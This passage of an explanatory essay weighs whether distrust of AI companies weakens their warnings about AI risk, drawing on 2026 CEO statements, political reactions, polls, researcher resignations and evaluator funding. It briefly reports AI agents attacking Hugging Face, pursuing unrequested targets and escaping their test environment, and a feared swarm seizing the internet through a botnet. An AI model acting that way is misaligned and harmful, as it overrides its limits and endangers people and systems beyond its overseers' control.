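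Warnings are also more persuasive when people can picture the harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia read stories about AI risks. All the stories increased concern, but those with identifiable victims increased it more than those with statistics, and readers' ratings of how vivid the stories were explained the difference. The Hugging Face story in Engagious's second script was also easier to picture than a list of worried executives, and it may have worked for that reason alone, whatever participants thought of Musk, Altman and Amodei.

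The ideal experiment would give readers the same warning about AI from either a scientist or the head of an AI company, to test whether the problem is a weak message or a distrusted messenger. If the message is weak, readers should barely react to either version. If distrust is the problem, the scientist should persuade them and the company head should not. Both could be true, and then a better messenger would help only a little.

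Even an unsigned warning about extinction may not be neutral, though, because readers who have heard the idea from Altman, Musk and Amodei for years may assume it comes from the AI industry. Distrust of the industry could then explain part of extinction's low score in the American and British studies, but the effect would look the same as a weak message. Researchers could ask people who read an unsigned warning where they think it came from, then check whether those who guess an AI company find it less believable. People who already doubt the risk may be quicker to suspect a company, however, so researchers would still need to randomly assign the named source.

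## The warnings of September 2026: who dismissed them and who did not

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of their own technology. Over the next two weeks the US president called the danger a hoax, the head of Nvidia said predictions of extinction were made up, and the British foreign secretary told the United Nations that the company heads were right. Many of the reasons people gave for dismissing the warnings had little to do with distrust of AI companies. The episode can't replace the missing experiment, though, because nobody controlled who heard which warning from whom.

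### From Amodei's essay to the Security Council

Alarm had been growing since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and called for a pause. OpenAI also published a post in which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national safety requirements, such as common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Lehane wanted international agreement on when development "should slow or stop".

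On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

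Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI agreed to it too. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

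Altman and Musk supported him that weekend. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On Monday Microsoft, whose chief executive had once played down the danger, published a code of conduct requiring AI to stay under human control. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped the same morning because a slower buildout could reduce demand for chips and materials to build data centers.

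On September 23 Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), adds that he called any chance of catastrophe unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and said that nobody should train a model without a very strong case that humans can control it. Amodei told the council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks. Remarks like this about one's own company can lead people to hear a warning as an advertisement.

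The companies' conduct that month gave listeners mixed evidence. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But both companies had released new models since calling for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases didn't strictly contradict what Amodei and Altman had said, since they had asked for slower progress, not a halt, but they did make the calls easier to doubt.

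### Trump's "hoax"

Trump answered on September 14 with six social media posts. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the fear that AI would destroy the world was wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia. He also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

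In one post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He had noticed that the company heads seemed to be arguing against their own interests. Listeners in the experiments on the mayoral candidate and the criminal found such speakers more persuasive, but Trump instead described a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Regulatory capture would have been a simpler answer to his question. A company will not win over a listener who thinks this way by making sacrifices, because a larger sacrifice only makes its behavior look stranger.

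Distrust of AI companies probably isn't the main reason Trump rejects the risk. He also rejects warnings about climate change, most of which come from scientists with no product to sell, so a more independent messenger would be unlikely to persuade him. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) lists reasons for his enthusiasm about AI, including a race with China that the United States is winning, a booming stock market, the construction of data centers and power plants, and technology executives who compete for his attention. If Trump regards the AI boom as his own achievement, he has a motive to dismiss anyone who threatens it.

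David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. During the September warnings, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. These are separate accusations against different people, since an AI company might want to frighten governments into restricting free rivals, while a former Biden official would be more interested in the election.

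### Huang's "made up"

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on stage at a conference run by a podcast when Trump called him, and he put the president on speaker. Huang said that worries about extinction were "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026).

Huang had a better argument than this phrase suggests. In an edited Chinese transcript, *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨, 2026), he says that safety must be taken seriously and that Coxon showed courage, but that nobody has a scientific basis for putting a probability on human extinction. He lists predictions that he considers failures: that radiologists would disappear within five years, that AI would write 90% of code within a year, and that the early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

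A poor forecasting record is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, whatever their motives. But Huang's examples came from different people, and most concern how fast AI would replace workers, not whether people could control it. Some of the forecasts may also have been early rather than wrong. Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that AI is now doing much of the work of building AI.

Huang thinks that companies can manage recursive self-improvement with ordinary engineering. According to *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), he reasons that a company may let AI improve itself internally because the company must still evaluate and test the product before release. The Hugging Face attack counts against this argument because OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment itself. Testing before release protects customers, but it doesn't protect anyone from harm a model causes during testing.

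Later that week Huang told CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Someone could agree with Huang and still worry about later years. In August Huang had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, so he does not seem to think that caution requires a belief in extinction.

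He also questioned the company heads' motives, saying, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). The word "must" suggests that he had already decided the warnings were baseless and was looking for a reason why intelligent people would give them. If so, his disbelief caused his distrust. In polls, this would look the same as distrust causing disbelief, because in both cases the people who distrust the companies would be the ones who doubt the risk.

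By Huang's own standard, listeners should also discount what he says, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. He also shows that an executive can promote AI without frightening people. He said yes when asked at the conference whether AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

### What did the companies stand to gain?

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a September 27 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, suggests that the companies may have wanted to advance political goals before the midterm elections and make money from their upcoming stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators said that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

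A warning could help a company sell shares by making it look like the careful leader of a powerful industry. It could also scare investors, who may expect slower growth and stricter rules. The fall in stocks after Amodei's essay suggests that investors thought a slowdown would hurt the businesses that supply AI companies. The fall is only weak evidence of how they valued Anthropic itself, since they could not yet trade its shares on the stock market.

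Trump's suspicions are hard to reconcile with those in the Associated Press story. Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, while the experts quoted in the story thought the companies would benefit from shaping the rules. Someone who hears both may miss the conflict and remember only that the companies seemed to have hidden motives.

What a speaker stands to gain is a reason to discount a warning, but the story doesn't claim that AI is safe. In it, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems already used to kill people.

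### Rejecting the rules without rejecting the risk

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety researcher might read this as a way to get companies to cooperate, while a rival might see a plan to keep Anthropic in the lead.

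Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. He argues that if they are paid as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people who have invested in Anthropic, and that if they are paid a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed, and says that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them.

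Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's essay called on governments to require the other leading companies to accept evaluators. In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Karpf could still reply that a law written by Anthropic will suit Anthropic. But that is an argument about who should write the law, and it gives people who accept it a reason to want stricter rules than Amodei does.

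Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, believed the warning but doubted the companies. He told the Security Council that the company heads were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to atomic energy and called for international regulation. Both men could take these positions without trusting Altman or Amodei to run their companies well, since they only had to believe that the companies could not be relied on to control the danger alone.

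Other opponents of a slowdown mainly cared about growth or China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or create new global institutions. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and would remain so, and that he would not "stifle growth". A person can hold these views while fully trusting Amodei. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory in AI would be worse than a small chance of catastrophe should oppose an American slowdown whether the warning comes from a company, a university or a government laboratory.

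The administration also moved toward some of Amodei's proposals without accepting his reasons. Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" while still calling the fears a hoax, and Amodei writes that a later White House accord titled "Super Intelligence" advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. People who want such safeguards may be able to get them without convincing politicians that the risk is real.

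### Tying safety arguments to Anthropic

Distrust of a company can spread to independent researchers on its own, but political groups had also been encouraging it before September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that some super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money to influence elections, called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. These super PACs had backing from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump.

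The accusation starts from real connections. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, who are also among the most influential donors to AI safety work. So they had a stake in a company that might benefit from some of the rules safety groups proposed. But a shared donor doesn't prove that the groups take orders from Anthropic, and some of them want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would hurt Anthropic badly.

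Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, took a more moderate view. He told the newspaper that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them.

A political group can weaken an expert's warning without proving that the expert works for Anthropic. In the Bayes' rule example, a 10% suspicion that an expert spoke for a company reduced the effect of the expert's warning by almost a quarter. A campaign that creates this much suspicion can weaken warnings from a whole community at once without discussing whether AI is dangerous. It can also reach people who had no opinion of Amodei and would not have connected the experts to him on their own.

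The accusation that a rule favors Anthropic may work better on politicians than on voters. Most people in the Slingshot Strategies poll could not tell the AI companies apart, so the accusation would mean little to them. Legislators are more likely to know the companies and to worry about helping one of them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field, and that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against.

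OpenAI's behavior makes the accusation harder to believe. In the spring, groups it backed said that safety rules would favor Anthropic, and Lehane blamed "doomers" for inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. By September, Lehane and Altman were asking for mandatory tests and slower development. If such rules helped only Anthropic, OpenAI, its main competitor, would have had little reason to support them. OpenAI may have decided, though, that the rules would now help it too.

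Safety groups also pay to spread their message. The British nonprofit ControlAI sponsored an episode of a popular science program on YouTube, and the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital media projects, according to its website. Sacks is right that the movement is organized and funded. But his phrase is misleading because it encourages people to treat the funding as a refutation of the movement's arguments, even though he has a super PAC of his own.

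### What the public believed

Before the September warnings, a substantial minority of voters already thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

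More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore gave priority to something else. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, so most of the 6% who chose AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. Distrust of the companies could contribute to the low priority, but it isn't needed to explain it.

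CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei had proposed. The poll was published six days after Amodei's essay but conducted before both the essay and the Hugging Face attack.

On October 8, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so Trump's main argument for speed had limited appeal. He did not gain much personally from the dispute either, since 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

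About three-quarters of Democrats in the poll said AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, which should worry people who hope to keep AI out of party politics. Most people in both parties wanted AI to stay under human control, so the parties may disagree more about regulation than about danger. But Trump had just told his supporters to think of AI risk as another version of the climate "scam", and he may have persuaded some of them.

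These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of AI companies makes most people dismiss the risk. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. If more than half of the country worries that AI will act on its own to harm people, then at least 35% must worry without having that trust. The calculation is rough because the surveys were taken almost a year apart, but the margin is large.

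People can easily distrust AI companies and also worry about AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the pollsters' reporters that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She wanted regulation because she didn't trust the companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked about self-driving trucks and *The Terminator*. People like Theusch may worry about AI without having taken anyone's word for it, so high concern doesn't prove that the public believed Amodei.

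The polls also cannot rule out a smaller effect. Suppose 60% of Americans worry about losing control of AI, but 65% would worry if the companies had a better reputation. A poll would report 60%, and nobody could tell from that number that the companies' reputation had lowered it. Distrust may also make some people think the warnings are a sales pitch and others think that careless companies are building something dangerous. Both effects could be large and still cancel each other out in the total.

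A pollster could get closer by asking whether people think the company heads mean what they say, and comparing the answers with belief in the risk. Even these results would need careful interpretation, because Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and still doesn't want to follow his advice, while another person might think Altman is insincere and AI is extremely dangerous.

Such a poll would show whether people believe the company heads, but it wouldn't show whether that belief is justified. Employees' private conversations would be better evidence of sincerity. If many employees argued in private about whether to stop training, marketing would be a poor explanation, because the public wouldn't be meant to hear them. But the employees could still be mistaken, and their fears wouldn't establish what Altman or Amodei thinks.

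## Leaving the companies and refusing their money

An employee who warns that AI could kill everyone can make the warning more credible by quitting. Leaving a well-paid job is a costly signal, an act that people find convincing because an insincere person would be unlikely to do it. A researcher who only wanted to make the company's software sound powerful could do so without giving up the salary.

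Suppose a listener thinks a researcher's warning is equally likely to be sincere or a sales pitch. Suppose also that a sincere researcher has a 10% chance of resigning over the danger, and an insincere one has a 0.5% chance. A resignation is then 20 times as likely to come from a sincere researcher, so it should raise the listener's estimate that the researcher is sincere from 50% to 95%. If sincere researchers were only twice as likely as insincere ones to post a warning and stay in the job, such a post would raise the estimate to 67%.

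A researcher who resigns in alarm can be sincere and still be wrong about AI. Suppose the companies employ 5,000 researchers, and one in a thousand would resign in alarm even if the danger were negligible, because some people worry more easily than others. At least one such resignation would then be almost certain, so a single one is weak evidence about the danger. But if a real danger would make one researcher in 200 resign, we should expect about 25 resignations instead of five. The number of people who leave and the reasons they give should therefore count for more than how dramatic any one departure is.

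### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, according to DW. He added that the company had "acted very responsibly". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

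Leaving Google probably cost Hinton little money. He was 75, and Google had paid US$44 million for the company he founded with two students, according to Startup Daily's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023). What he gave up financially is therefore weak evidence that he was sincere. But he was also warning that his own life's work might be a disaster, which few scientists would do for publicity.

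Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly once AI became as capable as people. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement. It banned criticism for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up 85% of his family's wealth and were worth about $2 million, by Alexander's figure.

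Such clauses make the public think a company is safer than its own staff do, because they silence only the former employees who would criticize it. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. Outsiders couldn't tell whether he had nothing to say or wasn't free to speak. In June he signed a public letter about the dangers of AI.

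After Vox published its story, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides, according to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI had released everyone, because anyone still under the agreement couldn't complain about it.

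Altman's promise meant that Kokotajlo might keep his shares, but this doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose them when he made his decision. A larger limitation is that he still had a separate duty of confidentiality. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not publish internal evidence to show why, so listeners had to take part of his case on trust.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

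On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to let insiders speak about risks. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind, TIME reported. In their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that the companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and risks that the public does not, and have little obligation to share it. Whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, and no law yet applied to many of the risks that worried the signatories.

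The letter asks companies to make four commitments. They would not enforce promises that stop people from criticizing them over risks, or punish critics by withholding money the critics have earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would let employees criticize them publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

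Hilton and colleagues offer almost no new evidence that AI is dangerous. They ask for conditions that would let insiders provide such evidence, and a reader who doubts the risk can support that request. They also accuse the companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and of keeping information about risks to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of danger is marketing.

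Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Anonymity protected their jobs, but it also removed much of their signatures' value as evidence of sincerity, because readers could not see who was taking a risk or what those people knew. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, so his signature was better evidence. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, none of whom needed anonymity, also endorsed the letter.

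A much larger letter followed in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic signed it. The number of signatures showed how common the concern was, but it was weaker evidence of each person's conviction, because employees risk little by signing a letter their bosses have signed.

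### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes another part of the post, which says that many executives and senior researchers sound calm in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, whereas the hype theory predicts that they exaggerate it.

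Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. TechSpot (2026) dates his arrival to July, which would make his stay even shorter. Someone who wanted both money and attention would have waited until the shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

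He did keep shares in OpenAI. They would gain value if his warning made AI look more powerful and attracted investors, but lose value if it helped bring about the slowdown he wanted. The shares leave some room for suspicion, though such a warning would be an odd way to try to raise their price.

Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected a company in a race to cut corners eventually.

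He also revealed no secret discovery. In a TIME interview, which appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. His main examples were recent AI results in mathematics and the Hugging Face attack, both already public. Readers can therefore judge much of his argument without trusting him, which they could not do with Kokotajlo's, though skeptics can complain that an insider should have had more to tell.

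Most of the researchers who have left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, so a listener might suspect that they were worried before they arrived. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. His work made the models more capable, and he told TIME that he regretted it. His background makes a knowledge bias less likely, just as an industrial past made the mayoral candidate's environmentalist speech more persuasive.

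Several colleagues supported Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger could have lost his job, and a company that markets itself as careful has little to gain when its own expert admits that it has no plan.

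Coxon said many colleagues agreed with him about the danger but stayed because they thought the race would continue without them. They thought it best to make their own work as safe as possible. The small number of resignations therefore doesn't show that most employees are unworried.

His intervention did not persuade everyone. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "sanctimonious doomer posting". The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more substantial point. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer was presumably sincere too, but the prediction was wrong, and resigning does not improve a person's forecasting record.

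### How a departure becomes company publicity

The companies Coxon criticized saw his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts before their stock market listings, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned.

This is evidence about the companies' motives, not Coxon's. The companies could have exploited his post whether he was right or wrong, and he had no power to stop them. But publicity can damage his credibility. Someone who hears his warning on the news and then hears much the same from Amodei may decide that the two had been working together.

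Anthropic's history adds to this suspicion. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman note in *'Gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI employees founded the company after leaving over safety concerns. Leaving was a sacrifice that made their concern more credible at the time, but it later made them very rich. People who remember this have some reason to wonder whether the next person to resign on principle will also found a startup.

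Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. He hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, which publishes forecasts of what advanced AI might do. Such a nonprofit will not make anyone a billionaire, but it depends on donors who think the danger is serious. A former employee who joins one gives up a financial interest in AI's success but gains a smaller, mostly professional interest in people being alarmed about AI.

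### Who pays the evaluators

Organizations can send a similar signal by refusing money. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading companies. Most of its income comes from other donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European Union's AI office.

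METR used to have a looser rule. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations that METR would take money from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. An employee's wealth may be mostly company shares, so an evaluator that relied on such gifts would have a stake in the share price. The stricter rule removes this problem, but METR gives up what may have become a very large source of money.

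The companies still give METR access to their models and "significant free tokens", the units in which they normally charge for use. METR discloses this, and its researchers need a great deal of computing to test models properly. But a company could withdraw this support after an unwelcome report, much as it could withdraw a grant.

Yoshua Bengio tried to get further away from the companies by launching LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025. It is developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero says its nonprofit structure protects it from commercial and government pressure. It does not need to sell a product, and because it does its own research, it depends less than METR does on companies' permission to test their models.

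LawZero's donors are less clearly independent of the industry. They have included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. METR also lists support from Schmidt's foundation and support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money. A critic can therefore trace part of both nonprofits' budgets to people who have had a financial stake in an AI company, even though neither relies on funding from such a company.

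The donors' history offers a partial defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors from the technology industry spent the past decade funding efforts to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so concern about AI seems to have led such donors to invest in Anthropic, rather than the reverse. But an investment can still change what someone is willing to fund later. A donor with Anthropic shares might readily fund research on dangerous models but hesitate to fund a campaign to shut the company down.

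The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's governing documents tied its funding to goals that matched those of the tobacco company that provided it. A similar condition in a grant to METR or LawZero would be much better evidence of influence than a donor's name. The public usually sees only the names, so nonprofits that want to answer suspicions about their donors' influence could publish their grant agreements.

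LawZero also has an interest unrelated to its donors, because it promotes an alternative to the companies' AI agents that looks more valuable if those agents are dangerous. This doesn't make Bengio's warnings insincere, since he gave them before LawZero existed. But it does give LawZero a reason to want people to believe the agents are dangerous, even if it is independent of the AI companies.

### Access to models and the power to block publication

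An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still be unable to publish what it finds. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it had.

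METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public to restricted within METR. The policy covers access to unreleased models, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. Companies would probably show METR much less if its staff could repeat everything they saw. But the policy also prevents outsiders from fully checking METR's independence. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove, but this helps only readers who already trust METR to keep that promise.

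Epoch AI, the research group that reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, once gave a funder too much control over disclosure. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It acknowledged the funding on December 20, the same day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

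Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the group had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this promise, but readers of the o3 announcement didn't know they were relying on it.

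Epoch AI then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could use those problems to check the company's results. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. This lower score did not prove that OpenAI had been dishonest, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems.

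Skeptics can reasonably keep FrontierMath in mind when they read Epoch AI's other work. But the source of funding matters most when a result favors the funder, and Epoch AI placed Anthropic's Mythos further ahead of the trend than OpenAI's model. Any wish to please OpenAI should have pushed that conclusion the other way.

### People who move between companies and nonprofits

A ban on company money doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at a company. The donors' decade of spending created what The Philadelphia Inquirer calls a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Karpf objects that Amodei's embedded evaluators might eventually seek jobs at Anthropic, and the same objection applies to evaluators at nonprofits. Besiroglu left Epoch AI within months of the FrontierMath apology to cofound Mechanize, a startup that sells AI companies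 simulated tasks for training their models.

Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might evade human control. Former employees like him understand how the companies work, and some have given up a lot of money to criticize those companies. But they may have friends there, and a hostile listener can say they are still Anthropic's people.

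Nonprofits could reduce the problem by making staff wait a year or two before joining a company they have evaluated, but this would make recruiting harder. Barnes says METR already competes with AI companies for the same researchers, because it has to assess complicated arguments that depend on exactly how a company trained a model. Companies offer enormous salaries, and an evaluator that also restricted its staff's next job might be left with independent people who could not follow those arguments.

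Safety researchers have had a similar dispute about company employees. Some think that a person who helps decide whether a model is safe should hold no shares in the company, because honestly judging it unsafe could cost them a fortune. Others reply that safety work would then pay much less than making models more powerful, and that strong researchers would choose the latter. Companies could instead give outside researchers the same access as employees but no shares. But they would still choose whom to let in, and might prefer people they expect to be agreeable.

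Full separation would answer most of these objections, but an evaluator with no access, no former employees and no free computing could study only what the companies release. The most dangerous models may be ones they keep to themselves. People who resign eventually have the same problem. Kokotajlo could speak from experience about OpenAI in 2024, but each new generation of models makes that experience less relevant.

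### Did resignations or funding rules change what people believe?

No published study appears to have tested whether resigning makes a person's warning about AI more believable to the public, or whether refusing company money makes an evaluator more credible. The available figures measure attention and general concern.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than Leike or Sharma. Public opinion had turned against data centers earlier in 2026, so more people were ready to hear something bad about AI companies. Many may also have shared the post because others were sharing it, which can happen with true and false claims alike.

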